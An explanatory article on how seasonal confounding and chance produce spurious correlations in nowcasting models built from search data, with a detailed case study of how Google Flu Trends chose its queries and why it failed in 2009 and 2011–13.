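# Spurious correlations in models built on search and behavioural data, and how inspecting features detects them

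## How models are built from searches and behaviour, and how the season gets in

People leave a record when they search, click, vote or post. Since the mid-2000s, researchers and companies have used these records to estimate things that are slow or expensive to measure directly, such as how much flu is circulating, where a market is heading, what personality someone has, or which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer. The quantity a model estimates is its target. Each input, such as the weekly frequency of one search query, is a feature. A computer goes through old data, finds features that rose and fell with the target, and gives them weight in a formula.

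Some of these features have a real connection to the target, as searches for flu symptoms do to flu. Others are spurious, meaning that they correlated with the target by coincidence or because a third factor, very often winter, affected both. Spurious features can predict the target well for years and then fail, because they have no direct connection to it.

Flu is the most researched case, and researchers want a model because the official number comes late. About 4,000 clinics and other outpatient providers report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. The reporting week ends on Saturday, reports are due on Tuesday, and CDC publishes on Friday and revises the figures later. Holidays lengthen the delay. International Business Times' *Flu Cases Surge Across US as CDC Data Shows Hospitalizations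 Jump* reports that the figure for the week ending 21 November 2026, 4.2% of visits, came out on 30 November.

Other figures take far longer to arrive. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* notes that in Thailand, a quarter of dengue haemorrhagic fever cases took more than ten weeks from infection to reach the health ministry. Hansen (2017), in *Web data mining for public health purposes*, points out that Germany assesses vaccination coverage when children start school, about five years after the vaccinations. Nowcasting is estimating the current value of a figure that officials will publish only later, and search data suit it because they are available almost immediately.

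The flu models estimate influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. CDC dropped the last condition starting with the 2021–22 season, but the early models were trained on data collected under the older definition. Because ILI is defined by symptoms rather than laboratory results, the count includes illnesses caused by other viruses. For the first week of 2015, CMU Delphi's *FluView (ILINet)*, an archive of the CDC data, lists 31,483 ILI visits out of 771,835, or 4.08%. Weighting each state by its population raises that to 4.21%. These are the values as of October 2017, after providers had almost three years to send late reports and corrections.

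### From logs to weekly series

A search log lists queries with their times and places. To turn it into a feature, modellers count the searches for a query in a given week and place, then divide by all searches there that week to get the query fraction. If 2,000 of 10 million searches were for "flu symptoms", the query fraction is 0.02%. Without the division, nearly every query would seem to grow more popular as more people came online.

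Most outside researchers get their series from Google Trends, a public service that works from a sample of searches. Google says it divides the count for a query by total searches for the place and period, then rescales the results to run from 0 to 100. Queries with few searches show up as 0. Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, and these are most visible in rare queries. The company warns against treating the series as a poll, since a spike means only that many people searched "for some unspecified reason".

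Researchers have built models from other behavioural data in much the same way. Wikipedia publishes hourly request counts for every article since December 2007, and *Forecasting the 2013–2014 Influenza Season using Wikipedia* (2014) used the counts for five articles, including "Influenza" and "Oseltamivir", a flu drug. On Twitter, researchers counted posts containing flu-related keywords. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to early work by Culotta. Hansen describes a workaround from 2006, when search logs were still closed to outsiders. Gunther Eysenbach bought a Google advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms", counted the clicks, and found that they correlated highly with flu cases in the following week.

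### Fitting the model

Correlation here means Pearson's coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Two series have an r of 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises. When r is near 0, a straight-line fit is little help in predicting one series from the other.

The simplest model has one feature:

ILI in week t = μ + α × (query fraction in week t) + error

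Fitting means choosing μ and α to minimise the squared errors over past weeks. Suppose this gives μ = 1 and α = 100, with both series in per cent. A query fraction of 0.02% then gives an estimate of 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3% of visits. The weeks used to choose μ and α are the training data.

Adding features improves a model's fit to the training data, or at least never worsens it. Hansen gives the example of a flu model by Yang and colleagues, who estimated 153 coefficients (for 100 queries, 52 past values of ILI and a constant) from 104 weeks of data. With more coefficients than weeks, a model can reproduce its training data exactly, including chance patterns, and still predict new weeks badly, which is called overfitting. Yang and colleagues limited overfitting with LASSO, a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. But when several features move together, LASSO tends to keep one and drop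 the others, and Hansen observes that the one it keeps may be the one whose correlation will not last.

The usual defence is to measure the model's error on held-out data, which are data not used to fit it. Cross-validation repeats this test by splitting the record into, say, five blocks, fitting the model on four and testing it on the fifth, until every block has been used for testing. With weekly series, the blocks should be whole seasons, because a week picked at random has neighbours in the training data that look almost exactly like it, which makes the test too easy.

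Feature selection, the choice of which candidate features go into a model, can be done by hand, by a statistical rule or by meaning. In early work with Yahoo logs that Hansen reviews, Polgreen and colleagues kept queries containing "flu" or "influenza" and, in one version, then removed those containing "bird", "avian" or "pandemic". This filter would still have kept "stomach flu", which is not influenza. Google instead ranked queries by how well they had matched past ILI and kept the top ones. This method is quick and needs no medical knowledge, but it ignores what the words mean, so it can select a query like "high school basketball" as a sign of flu.

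### Chance and the calendar

A search query that has nothing to do with flu can still correlate with it by chance. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani, 2024) starts from the standard result for independent observations. If n pairs of values are unrelated and their correlation is r, then √(n − 3) × arctanh(r) roughly follows the standard bell curve. With 260 independent weeks, 95% of unrelated queries would have correlations between −0.12 and 0.12. With four times as many weeks, the range would halve to about 0.06 either way. These ranges apply to a query picked in advance, and the best match among millions of random series will have a much higher correlation. More data can reduce chance correlations, provided the new observations are independent of the old.

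Observations in a time series are seldom independent. The statistician Udny Yule gave the classic warning in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English and Welsh marriages held in the Church of England correlated with the death rate at 0.9512 because both drifted in the same direction. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) revisits this example. Longer records do not necessarily remove such correlations. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies series in which each value equals the last one plus a random step. It proves that even distance correlation, a measure designed to detect any kind of dependence, settles at a random value between 0 and 1 instead of shrinking to zero as two independent walks get longer.

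Smooth series are also more likely to correlate by chance. Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity*, ran simulations in which false matches were far more common among smooth, simple series than among rough ones. As a caution, they suggest reporting each correlation with a score for how well each series compresses. This is hard to do for flu, because they recommend at least 500 points for a stable score and five years of weekly data give only 260.

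Winter brings flu, basketball, heating bills and searches for snow tyres. It is a confounder, a third factor that drives both a feature and the target. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey of the problem in machine learning, uses the term "world-induced" for correlations that exist in the world itself and not just in a badly drawn sample. The link between flu and searches for snow tyres is world-induced, so a bigger sample will only confirm it.

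How strong can such a link be? Take two series that do nothing but repeat every 52 weeks, each as a smooth wave. One is flu, with its peak in early February. The other could be anything that peaks k weeks earlier or later. Over any whole number of years their correlation is

r = cos(2πk/52)

The product of the two waves, averaged over a year, is half the cosine of the gap between them. Each wave has a variance of one half, so their correlation r is the cosine of that gap, even if the two series are otherwise unrelated. For peaks 3 weeks apart, r is 0.935. It falls to 0.57 at 8 weeks and zero at 13 weeks. At 26 weeks it reaches −1, so a query that peaks in midsummer would work just as well as one that peaks in midwinter, with a negative weight.

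Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations Between Time-Series?*, examined two waves a quarter of a period apart, which is 13 weeks for a yearly cycle. Their correlation is zero over complete cycles, but over a few weeks each curve is close to a straight line, and two straight lines correlate at 1 or −1.

The number of weeks in the record gives a false sense of security here. Statisticians correct for it with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. In the version that Medrano and colleagues quote, it is

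ν = n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/n) ρⱼγⱼ)

where ρⱼ and γⱼ are the correlations of each series with itself j weeks later, and the sum runs over all lags from 1 to n − 1. Put two pure yearly waves into this and ν comes out at 2, whether the record covers five years or fifty. Real winters differ in height and timing, and each one adds something, so five winters of weekly data are closer to five observations of a winter than to 260 independent ones. With five observations the 95% range for unrelated series is no longer 0.12 either way but about 0.88.

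The query that peaks three weeks from flu, with a correlation of 0.935, meets even that threshold. In a sense it should, because the association is real and will recur next year. But the association is with the time of year, and a significance test cannot distinguish that from an association with flu.

Held-out data cannot show whether a model has learned the calendar instead of flu, as long as flu keeps its usual timing. Such a model will do well on a held-out winter, because flu rises then too, but it will fail when flu comes at an unusual time. US flu activity most often peaks between December and February, but the 2026–27 season started unusually early. Scripps News' *Flu is spreading across the US. Here's what the CDC is seeing* shows that, in the latest CDC report, influenza-like illness made up 4.8% of visits and was far above the 2.9% baseline for the fourth week. A feature that followed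 only the calendar would have given the same estimate for this November as for an ordinary one.

### Reading the features

That leaves the features themselves. Feature inspection means reading the features a model uses, with their weights, and judging whether they make sense for the target. With search data this is cheap, since the features are mostly ordinary words. (Models that classify images are harder; people there often have to work from heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the result.)

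*Predicting antimicrobial drug consumption using web search data* (2018), a Danish study of antibiotic use, took some of its candidate queries from written descriptions. Among those that tracked antibiotic use best were "one" and "effect", which are suspect even without a statistical test. The study also allowed searches to precede drug use by up to 130 weeks, and several disease names matched best at a lag of about 52 weeks. The disease names were sensible queries, but the lag suggested a seasonal pattern.

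A query can be about flu and still correlate with flu cases mostly because both rise in winter, and a list of queries doesn't show how much of the correlation is seasonal. *Navigating Shortcuts* points out that a feature is spurious only relative to a task, and that recognising one usually takes knowledge of the subject. A basketball query would be a good feature for detecting when winter has arrived, but in a flu model it can cause errors when the flu season is unusual. The practical question is whether someone reading the features beforehand would have noticed the problem.

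## Google Flu Trends: choosing 45 queries from 50 million

The developers of Google Flu Trends read their features before relying on them and published a summary of their findings. Google launched the service on 11 November 2008. It gave daily estimates of flu activity for the United States and for each state, one to two weeks ahead of CDC. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009), published in *Nature*, explained how it worked. Five of the six authors worked at Google and one at CDC. They wanted a procedure that would find flu queries without relying on knowledge of flu.

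### From 50 million series to one number

The team started with the 50 million most common queries, on every subject, that Americans typed into Google between 2003 and 2008. Each query was an exact string, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" counted as separate queries. For each one, the team computed its weekly share of all searches in every state. The target was the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI), which the CDC reported for nine regions. The team had no CDC figures for weeks outside the flu season, so it left those weeks out of the fitting.

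The model has a single feature:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits in a region and week that are for ILI, and Q is the share of searches in the same region and week that are flu-related. β0 is the intercept, β1 is the slope, and ε is the error. (In the version printed in *Nature*, Ginsberg and colleagues wrote α for the slope and left out the intercept.) The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of its odds. A share has to lie between 0 and 1 but its logit can be any number, so a straight line fitted to logits never gives an estimate below 0% or above 100%. For small shares the logit is nearly an ordinary logarithm, so if β1 is 1, doubling the share of flu searches goes with about double the share of ILI visits.

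To find out which searches belonged in Q, the team tested each candidate alone. For every query, they replaced Q with that query's fraction and fitted the equation separately in each of the nine regions. This meant fitting 450 million models, which Google spread over hundreds of machines.

Each region had 128 weeks of training data, from September 2003 to March 2007. The team tested each query with fourfold cross-validation. They fitted the equation to 96 of the weeks, estimated ILI for the other 32, and correlated those estimates with the CDC's figures. Doing this for all four blocks of 32 weeks in each of the nine regions gave 36 correlations per query.

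Holding weeks back protects less here than it usually does. Fitting a model with one feature only multiplies that feature by a constant and adds another, which doesn't change a correlation except to flip its sign when the slope is negative. Apart from a small effect from the logit's curvature, a query's score on the 32 held-out weeks would therefore have been the same whatever the other 96 weeks looked like. Dividing the weeks into blocks does still favour consistency, because a query needs to follow flu within each block to rank high.

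The team combined each query's 36 correlations into one score by applying the Fisher transformation, arctanh(r), to each and taking the mean. The transformation stretches the scale near 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.36 to the transformed value, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.07. So a query that scored 0.95 in half its tests and 0.85 in the other half would rank above one that scored 0.90 in all of them.

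After ranking the queries, the team had to choose how many to use. They added up the query fractions of the top N, used the sum as Q, and found that N = 45 gave the best match to held-out ILI data in the cross-validation. The number depended on details of the procedure. At the launch, CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008) described a draft that had 53 queries and a separate model for each region.

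The sum of the 45 queries is unweighted. *Google Disease Trends*, a later paper by Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google, points out that each query therefore influences the estimate in proportion to its share of the total, so a change in even one popular query can move the result. The equation gives "symptoms of flu" no extra weight over a more common query that matches flu rates less well.

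Finally, the team pooled 128 weeks of data from each of the nine regions, 1,152 points in all, and fitted one intercept and one slope for the whole country. The estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures, with regions ranging from 0.80 to 0.96. The team then tested the model on 42 weeks of data between March 2007 and May 2008 that no earlier step had used. The mean correlation was 0.97, and the lowest regional correlation was 0.92. The model's estimates also had a correlation of 0.90 with figures from the state of Utah, to which it had never been fitted.

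The team also ran early versions of the model during the 2007–08 season and sent the results to CDC every week. On 3 March 2008, its estimates indicated that flu in the mid-Atlantic states had peaked in the eighth week of the year and was falling fast. CDC's data later confirmed this.

### Reading the topic table

Ginsberg and colleagues kept the 45 queries secret, but they sorted the top 100 into topics and published the number in each. The volume columns give each topic's percentage of all searches for those 100 queries, and the model's biggest topics come first.

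| Topic | Queries in the top 45 | Volume | Queries in the next 55 | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications of flu | 11 | 18.15 | 5 | 3.40 |
| Related disease | 1 | 6.66 | 3 | 3.77 |
| Antibiotics | 3 | 6.23 | 3 | 3.17 |
| Cold and flu remedies | 8 | 5.05 | 6 | 5.03 |
| Names for flu | 4 | 3.74 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Flu symptoms in general | 5 | 2.60 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Particular flu symptoms | 4 | 2.54 | 6 | 3.74 |
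| Symptoms of complications | 4 | 2.21 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Symptoms of related diseases | 2 | 1.66 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Antiviral drugs | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Flu remedies in general | 2 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated to influenza | 0 | 0.00 | 19 | 28.37 |
| All topics | 45 | 49.40 | 55 | 50.60 |

None of the 45 queries in the model were classed as "unrelated to influenza", but 19 of the next 55 were. Those 19, which included searches about high school basketball, made up more than half of that group's search volume (28.37 of 50.60 points). Because the model adds up query volumes, more than a quarter of Q would have come from searches unrelated to influenza if it had used all 100 queries.

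As the team added queries one at a time, the fit dropped steeply at number 81, "oscar nominations", one of the unrelated queries. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but it may have happened because the model summed the queries without weighting them. The Academy announces its nominations in late January, when flu is usually high, so the query matched well enough to rank 81st out of 50 million. But searches for it jump for a few days and then collapse, and if enough people search for it, the sum does the same.

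The team treated this reading as a test of the method. They had considered removing queries unrelated to flu before fitting anything, which would have saved a lot of computing, but decided against it partly because a filter might discard something useful. A filter would also have hidden any sign that the best-scoring queries were entirely unrelated to flu, which would have been evidence against the whole approach.

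The method passed. If the 19 unrelated queries had fallen at random among the hundred ranks, the chance of all of them landing below rank 45 would have been about two in a million. This figure is only a rough guide, because the team picked the cut-off after seeing which one fitted best. If the ranking had reflected only the winter season, there would have been no reason for pneumonia queries to rank above basketball queries.

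Still, a query that is not "entirely unrelated" to flu may be only loosely related to it. Queries that named flu or its symptoms made up less than a fifth of the volume in the model. Queries about complications of flu and their symptoms made up about 41%, and those about antibiotics and a single "related disease" made up another 26%. People get bronchitis and take antibiotics every winter, whether or not much flu is circulating, and antibiotics do not work against flu.

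The sample queries that Google released later support this. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, list "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" among the queries in the original model, and give the misspelling "pnumonia" as their example of a complication. By their count, queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2% of the model's search volume.

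That isn't obviously a fault, since ILI covers more than influenza and the model is partly meant to pick up other chest infections. Someone looking over the table in 2009 could reasonably have called it either a list of winter illnesses or a list of flu-related searches. In an ordinary winter, the two lists give nearly the same estimate.

### A cut-off, not a clean-up

According to many accounts of Flu Trends, Google's engineers removed irrelevant queries by hand. Smithsonian Magazine reported that they "manually removed" many terms that had nothing to do with flu. Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, which covered criticisms by David Lazer of Northeastern University, said that Google picked out obviously spurious correlations and removed them using unclear logic. Lazer and colleagues had written that the developers reported weeding out seasonal terms such as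 those about high school basketball.

The *Nature* paper does not support this. Ginsberg and colleagues mention basketball as a topic in the top 100 that was "not included in our model", but that was because it ranked below 45th. They kept the top 45 queries because that number gave the best fit, and they do not report removing any by hand at any stage. Cook and colleagues, whose team included one of the same Google engineers, also describe the selection as a sequence of steps based on correlation. In 2011 Google released the approach to the public as Google Correlate, a tool that finds the queries that best match any pattern a user supplies. In *Google Correlate Whitepaper*, Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues (2011) present automation as the main advantage, since earlier work had relied on people choosing queries carefully.

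Unreported pruning is possible, and nobody outside Google could rule it out without the query list. But the story of the clean-up seems to come from a misreading of the basketball sentence. At the launch, Helft (2008) had made the opposite mistake, implying that people chose the features by meaning from the start. The article, *Google Uses Searches to Track Flu's Spread* in *The New York Times*, said that the engineers "devised a basket of keywords" about flu and then looked up how often people had searched for them.

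A statistical rule chose the 45 queries, so inspecting them and finding that they make sense is evidence that the rule worked. If engineers had removed basketball queries by hand, the clean list would show only that they could recognise a basketball query. But no one had decided that such queries were the wrong kind of feature. They were left out only because they correlated slightly less well than the chosen queries, and over a different set of winters they might have been included.

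### What outsiders could check

The developers sorted the queries into topics themselves, and readers couldn't check the sorting. A spreadsheet published with the paper gave the weekly query fractions for the top 100 queries, but not the text of the queries. Farzad Mostashari, an assistant commissioner in New York City's health department, told Helft that the data could prove valuable if Google gave health officials enough detail about how the system worked to validate it scientifically.

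Lyn Finelli, who led flu surveillance at CDC, told CIDRAP News that Google refused because people could change their behaviour once they knew the terms, which would make the estimates less accurate. The *Times* story happened to include a query that the model used, and according to Copeland and colleagues, searches for it rose immediately.

Keeping the queries secret protected them, but it also kept them from anyone who might have questioned them. A list of 45 queries takes only a few minutes to read. An epidemiologist who saw "pnumonia" and knew how much of the search volume came from complications might have asked what would happen in an outbreak that caused fewer complications. Readers could have asked the same question from the topic table, but only if they didn't stop at the zero in the row for unrelated queries.

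### Nine regions, one winter

The main protection against chance matches was the requirement that a query fit the data in all nine regions. Ginsberg and colleagues argued that a random query is much less likely to match ILI in nine regions than in one. If one unrelated query in a hundred matched well in any given region, 500,000 of the 50 million candidates would pass there. If the regions were independent, the chance of an unrelated query passing in all nine would be one in 10¹⁸, and none would be expected to survive.

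That reasoning holds for coincidences but not for seasonal queries, because all the regions have winter at the same time. Schools in Ohio and Oregon play basketball in the same months, so a basketball query that tracks flu in one region will very probably track it in the others. For a seasonal query, the nine tests are close to one test repeated nine times, and most of those 500,000 could pass if they matched because of the season.

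Differences between regions help a little in filtering out queries unrelated to flu. Flu peaks in different weeks in different places, whereas the Oscar nominations come out everywhere on the same day, and a query with the wrong regional timing scores lower. The score drops only slightly, because a three-week gap between two yearly peaks barely lowers the correlation.

Differences between years are more useful. Pablo Chavez, a policy lawyer at Google, wrote in the company's *How we help track flu trends* (2008) that a few months of data would not have been enough, because every flu season is different. He credited the unusually severe season of 2003–04 with helping the engineers find more reliable terms. Basketball searches should not rise further in a bad flu year, so a query that does is probably following something more than the calendar. But the training data covered only four winters,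 which is very few for choosing among 50 million candidates.

The held-out data added one more winter, in which flu peaked in mid-February 2008, within the usual range according to CDC. CDC's *Influenza Activity* reports more deaths that season than in any of the previous three. The held-out data therefore tested the model on a somewhat different level of illness, but not on flu at an unusual time of year.

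The Oxford economist Jurgen Doornik built a model that used no search data, only past ILI figures and a few calendar terms for winter, summer and the school holidays. In *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*, Doornik (2010) fitted it to data up to June 2007 and then forecast the following year without using any data from that year. Its estimates were off by 16% on average, compared with 18% for Flu Trends, which used each week's searches.

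Flu Trends did better than the calendar model on root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. Its error was 0.58 percentage points, against 0.82 for the calendar model, so the searches probably did carry information about how bad the worst weeks were. When Doornik gave the calendar model CDC's figures as they came out, two weeks late, its error fell to 0.36 and it beat Flu Trends on both measures. A model using only the date and recent flu reports could therefore score well on the winter of 2007–08.

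Doornik also objected to judging estimates by correlation. Two series can be far apart and still correlate almost perfectly, and Flu Trends had underestimated most of the peaks. The use of correlation may also explain why the model's correlation was unexpectedly higher on new data (0.97) than on the data it was fitted to (0.90). Within a single winter, a curve that rises and falls at the right time will correlate well whatever its height, but over several winters it must also get the relative heights of the peaks right.

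Cook and colleagues took the good result on the held-out season as a sign that the model was not overfitting, and it was some evidence against chance matches. They also acknowledged that the five years of data used to build and test the model contained only seasonal outbreaks, so they could not test it on any other kind. Google also published estimates for the summer months, which the team had never been able to check against CDC's figures. In the spring of 2009 a new strain of flu reached the United States and kept spreading through the summer.

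## Google Flu Trends: the errors of 2009 and of 2011 to 2013

The new strain, an H1N1 virus that newspapers called swine flu, caused one wave of illness in the spring and summer of 2009 and a larger one in the autumn. The 2008 model underestimated both. Google replaced it on 24 September 2009. The new model tracked the autumn wave well nationally but began to overestimate flu in 2011. By January 2013, its estimates were more than double the CDC's.

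### Two waves of swine flu

Cook and colleagues at Google and CDC compared both models with CDC's weekly figures. They reported correlations and root mean squared errors (RMSE). The RMSE in this table is in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Period | 2008 model: correlation | 2008 model: RMSE | 2009 model: correlation | 2009 model: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 to March 2009 | 0.906 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.5 |
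| First wave (29 March to 2 August 2009) | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.945 | 0.1 |
| Second wave (2 August to 31 December 2009) | 0.916 | 2.3 | 0.985 | 0.7 |
| Both waves | 0.912 | 1.8 | 0.989 | 0.5 |

In the first wave, the 2008 model's estimates correlated weakly with CDC's figures. In the second, they rose and fell at the right time and peaked in the right week of October, but they were far too low. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn*, put the model's peak at 4.3% of visits, compared with CDC's 7.7%. Because of this underestimate, the RMSE was almost three times larger in the second wave than in the first, even though the correlation was better.

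Google built the 2009 model with data up to 13 September 2009, so its training data included the whole first wave. The model's correlation of 0.945 for that wave therefore shows only that some queries had followed the wave and that Google's procedure could find them afterwards. The real test began in late September. The 2009 model did much better than the old one in the second wave, although the first six weeks of that wave were also in its training data.

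Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured the size of each epidemic by estimating a normal level of illness for each week of the year and adding up how far the figures rose above it. By this measure, the 2008 model picked up about 3% of the first wave of the 2009 pandemic nationally. It picked up about 2% in New York City, where the spring wave was bigger than any other flu epidemic of the decade.

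Oddly, Olson and colleagues found a national R² of 0.91 for the first wave, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, whereas Cook and colleagues found 0.290. The choice of weeks probably explains the difference. Cook and colleagues began at the end of March and left out two weeks around the start of May because of the enormous media attention. Olson and colleagues began in late April and kept those weeks. A correlation that can change this much with the choice of weeks is a poor guide to whether a model detected an epidemic.

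### Sensible queries that followed the winter

Cook and colleagues also published what the two models consisted of, by share of search volume. (Their shares for the 2008 model differ a little from those in the original topic table, and neither column adds up to exactly 100%.)

| Type of query | Example | 2008 model | 2009 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complication of flu | "pnumonia" | 42% | 6% |
| Related disease | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
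| Antibiotic | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
| Cold or flu remedy | "robitussin" | 12% | 4% |
| Symptoms of a complication | "symptoms of bronchitis" | 6% | 11% |
| Particular flu symptom | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| Flu symptoms in general | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |
| Name for flu | "influenza a" | under 1% | 3% |

Only 14% of the queries in the 2008 model contained the word "flu". In the 2009 model 72% did.

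To see how individual queries had behaved, the team built models that each used one query from the 2008 list. Until the spring of 2009, the models for "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all tracked the CDC's figures closely. During the pandemic, the "symptoms of flu" model continued to track them, but the other two fell well below them, most clearly in the autumn wave.

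All three queries would pass an inspection, since bronchitis and pneumonia are known complications of flu and a doctor reading the list would have no reason to remove them. Four ordinary winters of data could not show how much of the queries' past correlation with flu came from flu patients, though an outbreak in May could.

The query "swine flu", by contrast, had not correlated with flu in earlier seasons, although it was very popular in 2009 and anyone choosing features by meaning would have included it. Cook and colleagues left such queries out and did not expect them to track later outbreaks either.

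Accounts differ on how the list came to change so much. Santillana and colleagues wrote that Google removed queries about complications on the basis of opinion, and Olson and colleagues called the process "qualitative". Cook and colleagues describe no such removals. They wrote that Google used the same basic method as before, with more data and a larger pool of candidates that included less common queries. Queries about complications and their symptoms still made up 17% of the new model's volume, so Google probably did not set out to delete them.

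The new data is the likelier cause. Flu circulated outside winter for more than five months, from the end of March to mid-September 2009, so queries that had matched only because of the season now scored worse. The new model had about 160 queries and the old one about 40, with only 11 in both. None of the queries about antibiotics remained. The larger pool must also have contributed to this, but nobody has published a comparison that separates the two effects.

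There is some doubt about whether the example queries are genuine. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, accused Google of releasing misleading examples. But when Santillana and colleagues used Google Correlate in October 2013 to find the 100 queries that best matched CDC's figures up to March 2009, the list included "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis", "symptoms of pneumonia", "robitussin" and "strep throat". This doesn't prove that the model used these queries, but the method would have selected queries like them.

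### Why the 2008 model came out low

Cook and colleagues offered three explanations for the 2009 error and did not choose between them. People searched less for flu complications, and those searches made up a large part of the old model. The virus arrived in spring and summer, when people with flu may use different words. The official figures may also have shifted, because people with mild illness went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic than later.

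The last of these can't have been the main cause. If more sick people had gone to the doctor while searching as they always had, CDC's figures would have risen faster than searches for every flu query, including "symptoms of flu", and the gap would have been largest in the first wave. Yet the 2008 model's peak was about 44% too low in both waves (1.5% of visits against 2.7% in the spring, and 4.3% against 7.7% in the autumn). However, people worried enough to see a doctor about a mild fever may also be the ones who look up "symptoms of flu". If so, that query could have kept pace with CDC's figures partly because both rose with worry.

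The time of year explains more, but by itself it would predict a recovery in the autumn, and the largest errors came in October. The evidence from bronchitis and pneumonia directly supports the explanation based on complications, but that explanation is incomplete. When the team built a separate model from each category of query, all but one gave estimates that were too low, so the shortage of searches extended well beyond complications.

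These two explanations may overlap. Google selected every query in the model for its fit to ordinary winters, so queries in any category could have scored well partly because they tracked the season. That seasonal contribution would be missing in an outbreak at another time of year, so every category would fall short, and those most tied to winter illness would fall furthest. This explanation matches what happened, but it is an inference, and a general change in how people searched could have produced much the same result.

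Google's researchers judged the service leniently. Cook and colleagues concluded that both models "performed well" before and during the pandemic, although they acknowledged that the old model did not do so in the first wave. Two years later Copeland and colleagues, also at Google, described the error as slightly underestimating swine flu. Olson and colleagues, who worked in public health and wanted to know whether the service would have given a warning, concluded that it had completely missed the first wave. They were right about the spring of 2009, because an estimate that stays below the normal level throughout an epidemic is useless as a warning, however high its correlation.

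In the Live Science article, Lazer called the first model "part flu detector, and part winter detector". The model peaked in October 2009, which a model that followed only the calendar would not have done, so it was responding to flu as well as winter. Lazer added that queries like "coughs" or "fever" may look related to flu but signal other seasonal diseases. Cook and colleagues gave "fever" as the example for the category that grew from 6% to 39% of the model in the 2009 update.

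Olson and colleagues found that even the updated model underestimated the spring 2009 wave by nearly 30% in the mid-Atlantic region and by about 70% in New York City, although its training data included that wave. In the autumn, its estimates for the city peaked three weeks too early.

### Two years of overestimates

Google had intended to update the model every year. According to Copeland and colleagues, it didn't because the 2009 model performed quite well in the seasons that followed. For the week starting 13 January 2013, that model estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, compared with the CDC's figure of 4.52%.

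The overestimates began well before January 2013. Lazer and colleagues found that Flu Trends was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. Few people noticed in the first winter because there was little flu, so the errors were small in absolute terms. In the first week of 2012, Flu Trends estimated 2.86%, while the CDC's figure was 1.74%. The gap of about 1.1 percentage points was less than a fifth of the gap in January 2013, but the estimate was already about 65% too high.

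Copeland and colleagues wrote that the service aimed above all to get the start and peak of each season right, and that the number of cases was secondary. It also did badly on timing. Olson and colleagues estimated that the model put the start of the season eight weeks too early in both 2011–12 and 2012–13, and the 2012–13 peak three weeks too late. The model also made 2012–13 look by far the most severe season in more than a decade, whereas traditional surveillance put it roughly level with 2003–04. The national R² for that season was still 0.90.

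A fairer test of a nowcast is whether it beats an estimate people could have made without it. In an earlier comparison, Lazer's group tested Flu Trends against a simple model that used only the time of year and CDC's reports from previous weeks. Flu Trends did worse, with a mean absolute error of 0.486 percentage points against 0.311 for the simple model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained information about flu that CDC's earlier reports lacked.

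### News coverage

Google blamed news coverage for the model's error in the 2012–13 flu season. The season started early and was moderately severe, and New York State declared a public health emergency in January. Healthy people who read about this may have searched for flu, and the model counted their searches the same way as those of sick people. Weiss (2013), in *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, quotes the Google engineer Christian Stefansen as saying that there were more flu-related searches in the US in early 2013 than ever before.

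Google had expected something like this and had built "spike detectors", which compared each query's latest count with its past variation and removed sudden jumps. According to Copeland and colleagues, Google had known since 2008 that most jumps caused by news last three to seven days, and it had designed the detectors for those. In 2012–13 the searches stayed high for the whole season, so the detectors did not catch them.

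Lazer and colleagues thought news coverage was a tenuous explanation for the errors. Google's main evidence was a chart of news coverage and prediction errors titled "2004–2013", but its coverage data seemed to start only in 2010, so it left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu of 2009. Coverage had also been intense during those events, yet the 2009 model's errors were fairly small. Heavy coverage in January 2013 also can't explain why the estimates were 65% too high a year earlier.

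The point about earlier scares is weaker than the point about 2011–12. Both scares fell largely within the period that Google used to train the 2009 model, so the selection would have favoured queries that had not reacted to them. The model did well in those months partly because it had been fitted to that data.

Google's own experiments also suggest that news was only part of the problem. Copeland and colleagues tried other methods on the worst weeks of the season. For the week in which the live model gave 10.56%, the same kind of model retrained on data up to 2012 gave 8.21%. Elastic Net, which weights each query separately and drops many of them, gave 5.82%, much closer to the CDC's 4.52%. The news and the searches were the same in all three cases, so whatever the news did to some of the queries, using an unweighted sum of queries chosen in 2009 made the error considerably larger.

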